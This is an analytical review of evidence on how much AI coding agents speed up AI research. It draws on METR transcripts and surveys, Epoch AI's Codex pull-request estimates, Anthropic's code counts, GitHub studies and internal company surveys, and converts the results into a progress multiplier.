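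This calculation assumes that without AI the researcher would have done the same mix of tasks, spending 16 of every 20 hours coding. If the researcher also split the day evenly before AI, the old day's work would now take five hours instead of eight, an uplift of only 1.6x. The square-root rule used earlier for METR's engineer would give a value uplift of 2x.

The table extends METR's example to its seven staff. METR didn't calculate the last column, which assumes an eight-hour day in which work outside Claude Code is no faster than before. The column uses each person's average hours, so the results are approximate.

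| Person | Hours with Claude Code per active day | Average number of main agents running | Time savings factor | Whole-day uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.3 | 2.32 | 11.6x | 11.6x (no hours left over) |
| B | 4.1 | 1.52 | 6.3x | 3.7x |
| C | 3.9 | 1.40 | 5.1x | 3.0x |
| D | 2.0 | 1.17 | 3.9x | 1.7x |
| E | 3.0 | 1.19 | 3.3x | 1.9x |
| F | 3.2 | 1.26 | 3.2x | 1.9x |
| G | 1.3 | 1.05 | 2.1x | 1.2x |

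The median falls from 3.9x to 1.9x. The upper bound is "soft" because someone could gain more from other AI tools, such as a chatbot for non-coding work, though METR doubts that its staff did.

If staff at an AI company had the same median uplift and the labour exponent were 0.5, the progress multiplier would be about 1.4x. That is a high estimate for January 2026, since it ignores task substitution and the judge's probable bias. But person A's 11.6x would convert to 3.4x, so the multiplier depends heavily on whether AI company staff work more like A or the other six.

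### Running several agents at once

Person A often has more than ten terminal sessions open and writes detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, then leaves agents running for one to three hours or more while starting others on different projects. Across the seven staff, time savings factors were higher on days when they ran more agents at once.

More agents may not have caused the higher factors, since people might start more of them on days when they have a lot of work that is easy to delegate. The additional work may also be less valuable. In A's most extreme transcript, which has a factor of 196x, A sent two messages to have an agent evaluate 23 software tools. The judge estimated that this would take a person 785 minutes, or about 13 hours. Somebody working by hand would probably have tried a few tools and picked one. Such extreme cases don't explain A's high overall factor,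 though, because the mean and median across A's transcripts are fairly close.

METR's first trial couldn't show whether running several agents saves time, so METR suggests that future trials let people work on several issues at once or give them issues large enough to split between agents.

OpenAI reported in September that by mid-August 2026, its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every workday of human labour. This ratio isn't a speed-up factor, since an hour of agent time may achieve much more or much less than an hour of a researcher's. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to check whether agents succeeded at researchers' tasks. In the six months before the report, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The time researchers spend correcting agents reduces the time saved.

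The length of the tasks people give AI is an even weaker guide to time saved. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May 2026, 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours. Users can make such a request even if the agent cannot fulfil it, and OpenAI describes the estimates as directional rather than exact.

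### Code merged into the Codex repository

Epoch AI adapted METR's method to finished code, which outsiders can see without access to transcripts. It studied 41 core contributors to the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from April 2025 to mid-June 2026. Three AI models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) estimated how long one experienced engineer would need to write each merged pull request without AI, and Epoch took the middle estimate. It then spread those hours evenly over the days when the contributor saved changes for that pull request, and added up each contributor's hours for each day.

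| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of estimated work | At least 24 hours of estimated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

On 8% of days in the second quarter of 2026, a contributor's code would have taken an unaided engineer at least 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. The 2% represents only two days, and its 90% interval runs from 0.7% to 5.8%. The rise since late 2025 is better supported because those quarters have far more data. However, Epoch calculated its intervals as if every day were independent, and a few very productive people could account for many of the days with the highest estimates.

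Epoch doesn't know how long the contributors worked, so it can't calculate a time savings factor. For somebody who worked eight hours, 24 hours of estimated work would mean a factor of 3x, and 12 hours would mean 1.5x. Assuming eight-hour days, 75% of days fall below 1.5x even in the latest quarter. But the contributors may have spent time on meetings, reviews or code in other repositories, which these figures leave out.

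The three judges ranked the pull requests in almost the same order, with log correlations between 0.95 and 0.98, but their time estimates differed. On the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch's choice of judges therefore affects how many days pass the 24-hour mark. Giving the models more time to think or the full code change made little difference in a test on 20 pull requests. METR's check against human estimates doesn't directly apply to Epoch's estimates, because METR's judge read whole transcripts.

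The dates are uncertain too. If an engineer works on something for four days but saves it only once, all the work appears to have been done in one day, whether or not they used AI. This could explain some of the very long days in 2025, but it would explain the later increase only if contributors had started saving their work less often.

Epoch treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, again because of task substitution. Agents may also write more code than a person would to get the same result. The judges were told to consider difficulty as well as length, but they saw only the code and its description, so they could still have mistaken extra code for extra work.

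## Counts of code written and software released

Epoch AI used AI judges to convert merged code into hours of work. A simpler method is to count the code people write, or the software they release, and measure how much the count rises once they have AI. This method doesn't require guessing how long the work would have taken by hand, and the records go back to before AI coding tools existed.

The best-known counts come from Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code's release in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor merged about 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. The essay also gives the baseline as 2021 to 2025 in one place and 2024 in another, but output per person was flat until 2025.

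### Why AI's share of the code doesn't measure speed

Suppose a programmer used to write 100 lines a day. Now an agent writes 80 of them, but instructing the agent and checking its work takes as long as writing those 80 lines did. AI writes 80% of the code, but the programmer is no faster. If instructing and checking took no time, the programmer would finish the 100 lines 5x as fast, and AI's share would still be 80%.

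AI can also write a large share of code while raising output only slightly. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognize AI-written Python functions in the public code of about 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US. According to the summary published with their data, this raised developers' quarterly output by only 3.6%, or 1.036x.

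Anthropic's two figures together seem to imply that people write more code by hand than they did before AI, which is unlikely. If a contributor merges 8 times as much code as before and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is 1.6 times as much as the contributor used to merge in total. Anthropic explains that its records miss some of Claude's code, and that the remainder includes files that other software generates automatically. The company's leaders have publicly put Claude's share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

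The 8x figure is more informative because it measures output, but Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code regardless of quality. Some of the code is work nobody would have done before. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

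### From 8 times the code to researcher uplift

In July 2026, Kwa argued that an 8x rise in code implies that Anthropic's researchers get more than twice as much done, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. His argument uses five quantities:

- U is researcher uplift, the serial labour uplift from the earlier formulas.
- M is the amount of code per person with AI divided by the amount before AI, here 8.
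- g is the speed-up on coding, measured in code per hour of coding.
- s is the share of time spent coding before AI, again one half.
- ε is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work.

M and g differ because researchers can change how many hours they spend coding. If they code 5x as fast but spend half as long on it, they produce only 2.5 times as much code. Kwa assumes that they divide their time to get the most value, and that AI doesn't speed up anything except coding. The constant-elasticity formula then gives U for any g, and the amount of code follows from both:

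M = g^ε ÷ U^(ε − 1)

With an elasticity of 1, researchers keep spending half their time on coding, so g equals M and the uplift is M^s, or √8 = 2.83x. For other elasticities, Kwa solves for the g that would produce 8 times as much code:

| Elasticity (ε) | Speed-up on coding (g) | Share of time on coding with AI | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
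| 1 | 8.0x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly changes with the elasticity because two effects nearly cancel. At a low elasticity, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less of their time coding. For them to still produce 8 times as much code, coding must have become extremely fast, which frees up many hours for other work. At a high elasticity, extra code is very useful and researchers spend nearly all day on it, so coding needs to be only 4 or 5 times faster for them to produce 8 times as much.

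With an elasticity of zero, code and other work are useful only in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, researchers could at most double their other work by spending the whole day on it, so they could use only twice as much code, and an 8x increase would be impossible. Kwa also considers elasticities below 0.5 implausible, because they would require coding to be more than 23x faster and to take up less than 17% of researchers' time.

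The close agreement is partly luck. Kwa shows that small changes in the elasticity have almost no effect when M is near e² (about 7.4), and Anthropic's figure of 8 happens to be close to that. If M were 20, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4x at an elasticity of 0.5 and 6.0x at an elasticity of 2. If Anthropic's count keeps rising, it will become less and less informative about uplift unless someone also measures how researchers spend their time.

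The share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI matters more. At an elasticity of 1, 8 times as much code would imply an uplift of 2x if that share were a third instead of half, and 1.7x if it were a quarter. Kwa says a more thorough analysis should vary this share.

In another version of the model, he does relax the assumption that AI speeds up all code equally. The speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code, so if AI speeds up low-stakes code by 27x, it speeds up high-stakes code by 3x. Most of the additional lines are then low-stakes and worth less. If low-stakes code took up between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, the uplift is between 2.66x and 2.33x.

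Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x. With a labour exponent of 0.5, that converts to a progress multiplier of about 1.6x, which is compatible with Anthropic's statement that it is progressing less than 2x as fast.

### Reasons to doubt the 8x

These estimates assume that the new lines are worth about as much as the old ones. Kwa's first concern is that AI writes more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, the ten developers who finished issues both with and without AI added 1.83 times as many lines when AI was allowed (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). Dividing the 8-fold increase in code by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code, and the model with low-stakes code then gives an uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

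Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the count by much more than a factor of two. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. For wordiness to explain this rise, the newer models would have to be far wordier than earlier ones, and he has heard that they aren't. But he adds that people who produce code too fast to read it may let it become more bloated.

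One reader who replied to his argument suggested having an AI delete as many lines as it can from samples of human-written and AI-written code without changing what the code does, then comparing how much is left. Anthropic could run this test on its own code, separately for research and products.

A second concern is Cadillac tasks, which here means code that works but is barely useful. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to build a web page for watching long agent runs, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single sanity check. Suppose someone spends an hour using AI to write code that would take 25 hours by hand. If they spend their time sensibly, the code should be worth at least as much as an hour of other work, but that could be as little as 4% of the value of 25 hours of ordinary coding.

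Staff may also spend time writing code for its own sake, because coding with AI can be fun. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI gets faster, whereas wordy code should inflate the count by a roughly constant factor.

Readers also objected that much of the new code may belong to products such as Claude Code. Writing product code does little to speed up research. Anthropic's count covers everyone who merged code in the past twelve months, so it combines researchers' gains with those of product engineers.

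Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. Nate Rush, who worked on METR's first trial, finds an uplift of 2x plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one number. Rush estimates that the real increase in code is closer to 2.5x if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. In Kwa's simplest model, that gives an uplift of 1.6x and a progress multiplier of about 1.26x.

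The disagreement is largely about whether to trust the model or the code count. Kwa takes the 8x as mostly real and infers that code must be a reasonably good substitute for other work. Someone who already believes that code is a poor substitute can instead infer that much of the code must be waste, because people would have little use for 8 times as much. The amount of code alone can't settle this, but studies that follow code further towards finished work can help.

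### A company that set out to double its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code, so the conditions were unusually good for AI.

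The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. But many other things could have changed over that year, including the pressure to meet the target.

To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used it, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Comparing adopters with non-adopters directly would be misleading because early adopters were already much more productive. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the right answer if adopters' output would otherwise have followed the same trend as their coworkers' output. Adopters' output was flat before they started using AI, which supports this assumption but can't prove it, because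 a developer might have started using AI and working longer hours in the same month.

The estimate depends heavily on how one separates AI's effect from general changes at the company:

| Comparison | Pull requests, relative to no AI or to early 2025 |
|---|---|
| Raw increase from early 2025 to April 2026 | 2.09x |
| Each developer before and after AI, at April 2026 levels of use | 1.72x |
| The same, allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month (preferred estimate) | 1.46x |
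| Average over all months of AI use, with the same allowance | 1.22x |
| Average effect when only developers who haven't yet adopted AI serve as the comparison | 1.14x to 1.18x |

The last two estimates in the final row are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these estimates are too low, because they average a gain that grew over time and attribute much of the rapid increase in early 2026 to general changes at the company. The comparison group was 113 developers who seemed never to use AI, but 36 of them had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-authored. Their gains from AI would lower the estimated effect.

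Output rose by only about 12% when developers first adopted AI, and most of the 1.46x came as they used it more. The later increase is weaker evidence of AI's effect, since productive developers also accumulate more AI-written code. The models also improved over the same months, and the study couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of more practice.

#### Did developers just chase the target?

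Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of pull requests changed little when the company announced the target. Pull requests for new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make it less likely that developers gamed the target, but they don't measure the value of the extra code.

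The gain was 1.44x in code repositories created since 2022 and 1.12x in older ones, where it could have been due to chance. This fits METR's finding that early-2025 tools didn't help developers on old, familiar projects, though the newer repositories also used more modern programming languages.

If AI researchers had the same 1.46x increase in code output, spent half their time coding before AI and had an elasticity of 1, their uplift would be about 1.2x and the progress multiplier about 1.1x, far below the figure implied by Anthropic's 8x increase. Anthropic had newer models by the second quarter of 2026 and probably keener users, but it also counted lines of code, which rise faster than pull requests. In He and colleagues' data, without adjusting for the month, the number of lines changed rose about 2.2x at April 2026 levels of AI use, and the number of pull requests rose about 1.8x.

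### From lines of code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed this narrowing through to finished software. They combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used its AI tools. They studied autocomplete from 2022 and two kinds of coding agents from 2025: those a developer supervises as they work, such as Claude Code, and those that work alone until they finish a task, such as Codex running remotely.

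They matched each person who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because developers from the same year might have been using AI privately, which would hide part of its effect. People also tend to try new tools just before a busy period, so they only used matches who had opened a pull request on the corresponding date.

As a check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect. Commits, which are saved sets of code changes, rose 23% after people adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Even if busy periods caused all of that rise, they could explain only a small part of the increase after people adopted agents. But the design can't rule out the effects of other changes from year to year.

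These are the estimated effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, adding together all three kinds of tools:

| What they counted | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x (+180%) |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Software releases | 1.3x (+30%) |

AI appears to have made developers 17 times as productive when only lines of code are counted, but it appears to have barely changed their output when releases are counted. The totals combine effects from different groups of people, so they don't describe one group that adopted each tool in turn. The release figure excludes agents that work alone because their effect on releases is hard to isolate.

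The averages give every developer equal weight, and developers who had been less active gained more. Supervised agents multiplied commits by 2.09 on average, but by only 1.62 among the most active quarter. Professional researchers at an AI company are probably more like the active group. The 1.3x estimate for releases is also based on far fewer people, because the method needs developers who had released software shortly before adopting AI. It may understate their gain, since their releases might have become larger or better as well as more frequent.

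Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new human effort. Their best fit to the autocomplete data has an elasticity of 0.25 between the two. In this fit, even unlimited code would increase output at the next stage by at most about 1.6x if people put no more effort into that stage. Agents did better than that because they also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests.

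This elasticity differs from Kwa's, which describes how researchers divide their time between coding and other work. But if Kwa's elasticity were also 0.25, coding at Anthropic would have to be about 270 times faster to explain 8 times as much code, which would be a reason to suspect that a lot of the code adds little.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether more new software reaches users. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser also increased, and a long decline in new Android apps stopped. However, Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total use. Each month's new Android apps together got about as many downloads in their first three months as before, and downloads of new Chrome extensions fell. For Apple apps, they counted ratings instead of downloads,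 and these were also roughly flat. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

The additional apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. People also have limited time for apps, so a better app may take users from an older one without raising total use. AI research doesn't have this last limit, since a company can benefit from every useful improvement its researchers find. The store data are therefore more useful for showing the problems with counting finished products than for estimating the progress multiplier.

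### Human review as the new bottleneck

AI has sped up writing code much more than checking it. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose 3.1x from early 2025 to April 2026, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5x. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle.

The company coped mainly by having people review less. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewers covered rose from about 19% to 84%. Pull requests that got a careful human review took longer than before. The slowest tenth of these took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the increase.

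The merged code didn't become obviously worse. Developers didn't revert a larger share of changes, and bug fixes weren't especially likely to follow AI-authored pull requests. But these checks cover only short periods and miss problems such as code that is hard to maintain. If defects surface months later, the pull-request count will have overstated the gain, because it leaves out the time needed to fix them.

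Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change, and the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service. A better AI reviewer would let staff merge more code without spending more time reviewing it, though this would help less with throwaway experiment scripts, which need little review.

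## What technical workers report about their own productivity

Counts of code and releases can't measure what the extra output is worth, but the people who produce it may have some idea. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had raised the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on how METR worded the question. When METR asked about speed, the median was 3x.

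These answers are opinions about the tools of early 2026, when half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code. If AI researchers gained as much value as the respondents reported, the gain would convert to a progress multiplier of 1.18x to 1.41x, assuming a labour exponent of 0.5.

### Who answered

The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and PhD students, and 48 founders and managers. On average they had 12 years of programming experience, but only 7 months of experience with coding agents. METR found them through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their professional contacts. It paid about 70% of them an average of $200 each.

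Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though its staff and their contacts responded far more often. People who finish a long survey about AI may have thought about the subject more than most, or have unusual views on it. Nobody knows how the other 98% would have answered, and emailing more people wouldn't show how those who don't respond would answer.

METR started with 359 responses and removed ten that looked careless. It gave each response points for suspicious answers and dropped those with more than five. The most common problem was a breakdown of the working week that added up to far more than 100%. Respondents also got points for claiming more experience with AI agents than with language models in general, or for saying that AI raised their speed but lowered the value of their work.

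Respondents got points toward removal for saying that AI had become less useful to them over time, which could be true. But METR removed so few responses that this rule can't have changed the medians much. Most of the main results stay the same with a stricter or looser filter, although the 3x figure for speed is less stable.

### Asking about value instead of speed

METR asked mainly about value because it expected answers about speed to overstate the gain. It told respondents to judge value by what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable, and asked about it in three ways:

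| Question, in paraphrase | What it measures | Answer equivalent to 2x |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, how many months would you have needed to deliver work as valuable as last month's? | Value uplift, as a serial uplift | Two months |
| How many copies of you, without AI, would your team have to hire to replace you? | Value uplift, as a parallel uplift | Two copies |
| What fraction of the value of your work would you have produced without AI? | Value uplift, after dividing 1 by the answer | One half |
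| How much does AI change the time your tasks take? | Speed-up factor | Half the time |

The speed question does not specify whether respondents should consider old or new tasks. METR guesses that Anthropic's staff think of new tasks when they answer similar questions.

A single Cadillac task, which people do only because AI has made it quick, can greatly inflate the speed-up they report. METR gives the example of an academic who spends 10% of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week's work, so the whole week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long without it. The academic could truthfully report a speed-up of 3.9x even if the website had little value. METR expected many cases like this and was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger.

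*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google and its partners, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly 7 hours a week. If a scientist works 40 hours a week and would have needed 47 to do the same work without AI, the speed-up is about 1.2x.

OpenAI's survey of 251 scientists, which accompanied a study of ChatGPT use, *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), produced larger estimates. Respondents thought research coding would take about three times as long without AI, and coming up with ideas about twice as long, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026). Both surveys could be accurate, because a scientist may code three times faster but code for only a few hours a week.

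### Do the answers fit together?

Answers to the three value questions should be related. The first and third should agree, because a person who would have needed two months to match last month's work would have produced about half of its value in one month. METR found a clear discrepancy between those two and couldn't explain it.

Respondents should give a higher number for copies than for months, because extra people help less than extra speed. Under the square-root rule, somebody who answers two months should ask for four copies. That rule is meant for whole companies, and replacing one person with two may waste less effort, but METR still expected a difference and found no clear one. Respondents may not have thought about coordination, in which case their answers about copies only restate a general impression that AI doubles their output.

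Across respondents, answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated. Some people found one version much easier to answer than the others, but using each person's preferred version gave similar results. These checks can detect random or careless answers, but not an error that affects every answer in the same way, such as everyone overestimating AI's help by half.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group it examined. They may have answered more realistically because they knew that developers in METR's first trial had overestimated how much AI helped them, or they may have overcorrected and guessed too low. METR also considers the possibility that its staff do different work from other respondents, or are less able to switch to tasks where AI is especially valuable. It leans weakly towards the first explanation, that its staff answered more realistically.

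Low use of AI seems an unlikely reason, since January 2026 transcripts from seven METR staff suggested a median time savings factor of 3.9x on work with Claude Code. If METR's preferred explanation is right, other people's answers are too high, and telling them about the earlier trial might lower their answers.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who claimed an uplift of at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. Two had public work that METR could examine, and it is confident that both overstated their gains. It doubted two others because what they said agents had done for them didn't fit its own sense of what agents can do. One person did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this increased speed or quantity rather than value. The last two gave too little information to judge.

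METR found no convincing case of a 10x gain in value among these seven respondents. But it picked them because their claims were extreme, and extreme claims are the most likely to be wrong. They make up 2% of the sample and hardly affect the median. Their cases are weak evidence of whether a typical respondent who answered 2x was exaggerating, though METR suspects that people would have given lower numbers if they had thought for longer.

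### What people would give up to keep AI

Another check on the answers is how much money people would give up to keep AI. The median respondent said they would sacrifice 29% of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. If pay were exactly proportional to the value of a person's work, this would imply an uplift of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.29), or 1.4x, which happens to match the low end of the value answers.

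The salary an employee would give up to keep using AI doesn't necessarily reflect how much more they produce with it. If AI doubles an employee's output, most of the gain goes to the employer, so the employee might give up very little salary to keep it. An employee might also give up salary just to avoid tedious work. METR regards the evidence as weak for these reasons and because the data are poor. It had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate each person's salary from their employer and location, and some respondents offered to give up more than their estimated salary.

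METR now thinks it should have asked what AI access is worth to employers, and what people would pay for other useful things, such as the internet or their calendar. It also suggests making the choice real by taking away some people's AI for a month. People's answers would be more credible if they had consequences.

OpenAI's question about headcount avoids part of the problem because it is about the team's resources, not the employee's own money. If researchers would give up to 40% of their team to keep their coding agents, they think the remaining 60% with agents is as good as the whole team without them. This is a parallel uplift of 1.67x, or a serial uplift of about 1.3x under the square-root rule. The question is still hypothetical, and the researchers weren't choosing which colleagues would leave.

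### Can the answers be corrected?

METR says that surveys have generally found larger gains than field experiments. Part of the difference may come from better tools, since most of the experiments date from 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys from 2025 or later. To measure how biased self-reports are, researchers need to ask people about their productivity and also measure it in the same study. METR knows of only one field experiment that did this, its own early-2025 trial.

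In that trial, the developers estimated their speedup at about 1.25x, roughly 1.5 times the measured 0.84x. If the survey's respondents overestimated by the same ratio, a reported 2x would really be about 1.35x, and the progress multiplier would fall from 1.41x to about 1.16x.

This calculation is only an illustration. Chance alone makes the ratio uncertain, and across the trial's confidence interval the corrected value of a reported 2x ranges from 1.15x to 1.57x. A ratio may also be the wrong kind of correction, and a single pair of averages can't show which kind is right. The developers overestimated the time they saved by 39 percentage points. A reported 2x implies a 50% time saving, and subtracting 39 points leaves 11%, or 1.12x. Subtracting 0.41, the difference between the developers' estimated and measured speed-up factors, gives 1.59x instead.

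The survey's respondents also had mostly newer tools than the trial's 16 developers. They did many kinds of work and estimated the value of all of it, while the developers estimated the time they spent on coding issues in projects they knew well. Applying the ratio to the survey's lowest median, 1.4x, gives 0.94x, which would mean AI was making typical technical workers slightly less productive in early 2026. METR's later trial makes that doubtful, at least for open-source developers.

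People don't always overestimate how much AI helps them. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) describes a study of GitHub Copilot in which participants underestimated their gains, so dividing their answers by 1.5 would have increased the error.

A correction would be easier to defend if researchers knew why the developers were wrong. In *Does AI really make coding faster?*, Nate Rush told Davison that the trial didn't fully explain the gap. The same mistake may be common among users of newer tools if the developers confused less effort with less time, but it may have largely disappeared if it came from a particular way of working with Cursor in early 2025.

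### Why the trend may be more reliable

METR also used the same wording to ask respondents to estimate their value uplift for a year earlier and a year later. The last column shows their median answers divided by the trial's ratio.

| Month | Median answer | After the illustrative correction |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, from memory | 1.3x | about 0.87x |
| March 2026 | 2x | about 1.35x |
| March 2027, forecast | 2.5x | about 1.7x |

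The correction turns the first row from a gain into a loss, but it doesn't change how fast the numbers grow. In both columns, uplift rises by about 54% in the first year and 25% in the second. If people always overestimate by the same ratio, that ratio cancels out when one answer is divided by another. A forecaster could then use the survey to estimate how fast uplift is growing without knowing its current level.

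Some evidence suggests a steady bias. The returning developers' speed-up factor in METR's late-2025 trial was about 1.45 times the figure from the first trial, close to the survey's 1.54. But the trial figure is imprecise and probably too low because of the missing developers and tasks.

Respondents gave the March 2025 figure a year later, so it relies on memory. METR notes that the figure matches what developers in its first trial thought at the time. But those developers were wrong, so the match suggests that people remember their old impressions, not that the impressions were accurate. Respondents also gave all three answers in one sitting, and anyone who knows that AI has improved will probably give higher figures for later dates.

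The bias could easily change as AI improves. People who haven't worked without AI for a year may forget how long tasks took, or lose some of their skill, and so overestimate how long they would need without it. Agents produce a lot of visible output for little effort, which may feel more productive than it is. As more of people's work consists of tasks they would never have done without AI, answers about speed will rise further above answers about value. But the bias could also shrink, because large gains are easier to notice than small ones and people may hear about earlier overestimates and become more careful.

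According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model in autumn 2026 rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Better models could account for part of the increase, but so could a growing bias in the self-ratings or a different group of respondents, and either of these could be mistaken for faster AI progress.

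METR wants to survey the same people again, which would remove the last of these explanations and show whether they really report 2.5x in March 2027. It also recommends asking managers or people who study productivity, who may judge the gains more objectively than the employees do. Redwood Research would rather hear from staff who understand the different definitions of uplift than from a representative sample. Better-informed respondents should find the question less confusing, but they could still misjudge how much AI helps.

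## Surveys inside the AI companies

Staff at the leading AI companies use AI on the work that the progress multiplier describes, and they often get new models before anyone else. Since 2025, Anthropic has published its employees' estimates of their own productivity, mostly in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The headline figure rose from 1.5x in August 2025 to about 4x in April 2026, but the questions, respondents and type of average also changed during that period.

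### The surveys in order

The earliest figures come from forecasters, Lifland and his co-authors on *AI 2027*. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they asked a few researchers at frontier AI companies how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress, which is close to asking for the multiplier itself. Lifland summarized the answers of four researchers as 1.1x to 1.2x for their whole company. He later listed five answers: 1.05x to 1.1x, 1.15x, 1.2x, 1.3x and 2x. The lowest answer came from someone who no longer worked at the frontier.

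Lifland thought that even these answers were too high. From their other replies, at least two respondents seemed not to have distinguished between faster researchers and faster progress. The scenario assumed only 1.05x for December 2024, though its baseline was slightly different because it allowed AI from 2023, while the poll compared the present with a world without any AI released after 2022.

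In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 staff. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, they used Claude in 60% of their work and reported a 50% productivity gain (1.5x). A year earlier, according to *Anthropic Publishes Internal Research* (2025), the figures were 28% of work and a 20% gain (1.2x).

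Staff also said that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. If Claude helped with 60% of all work, about 16% of the total was new. If the 50% gain included this new work and all of it was worthless, the real gain would be about 26%.

For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic asked a much smaller group to test the model. The 18 participants came mainly from the 30 staff who used Claude Code most. Each spent more than two hours using the model for their own research tasks, took notes, and then estimated how much more productive it made them. The median estimate was a gain of 100% (2x) and the mean was 220% (3.2x). Most would rather have lost the new model than Claude Code, so much of the gain came from the tool and would have remained with an older model.

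Heavy users probably gain more from AI than their colleagues do, so the company-wide average was probably lower. Two hours is also too short to find out whether the code causes problems a month later.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. In it, 16 staff gave estimates from 30% to 700% (1.3x to 8x). The median was again 100%, and the mean was 152% (2.52x).

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reported widely varying survey answers, with a geometric mean of about 4x compared with no AI. It did not state how many people answered. The card's sample of 18 is from a separate survey on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One of the 18 thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around the model.

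Anthropic published more about its Mythos Preview surveys later that month, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes a big gap between what staff thought the model could already do and what they expected it to do within three months. Most did not expect it to replace an entry-level colleague by then, but they gave it nearly even odds of handling vague week-long tasks and better odds of handling well-specified ones.

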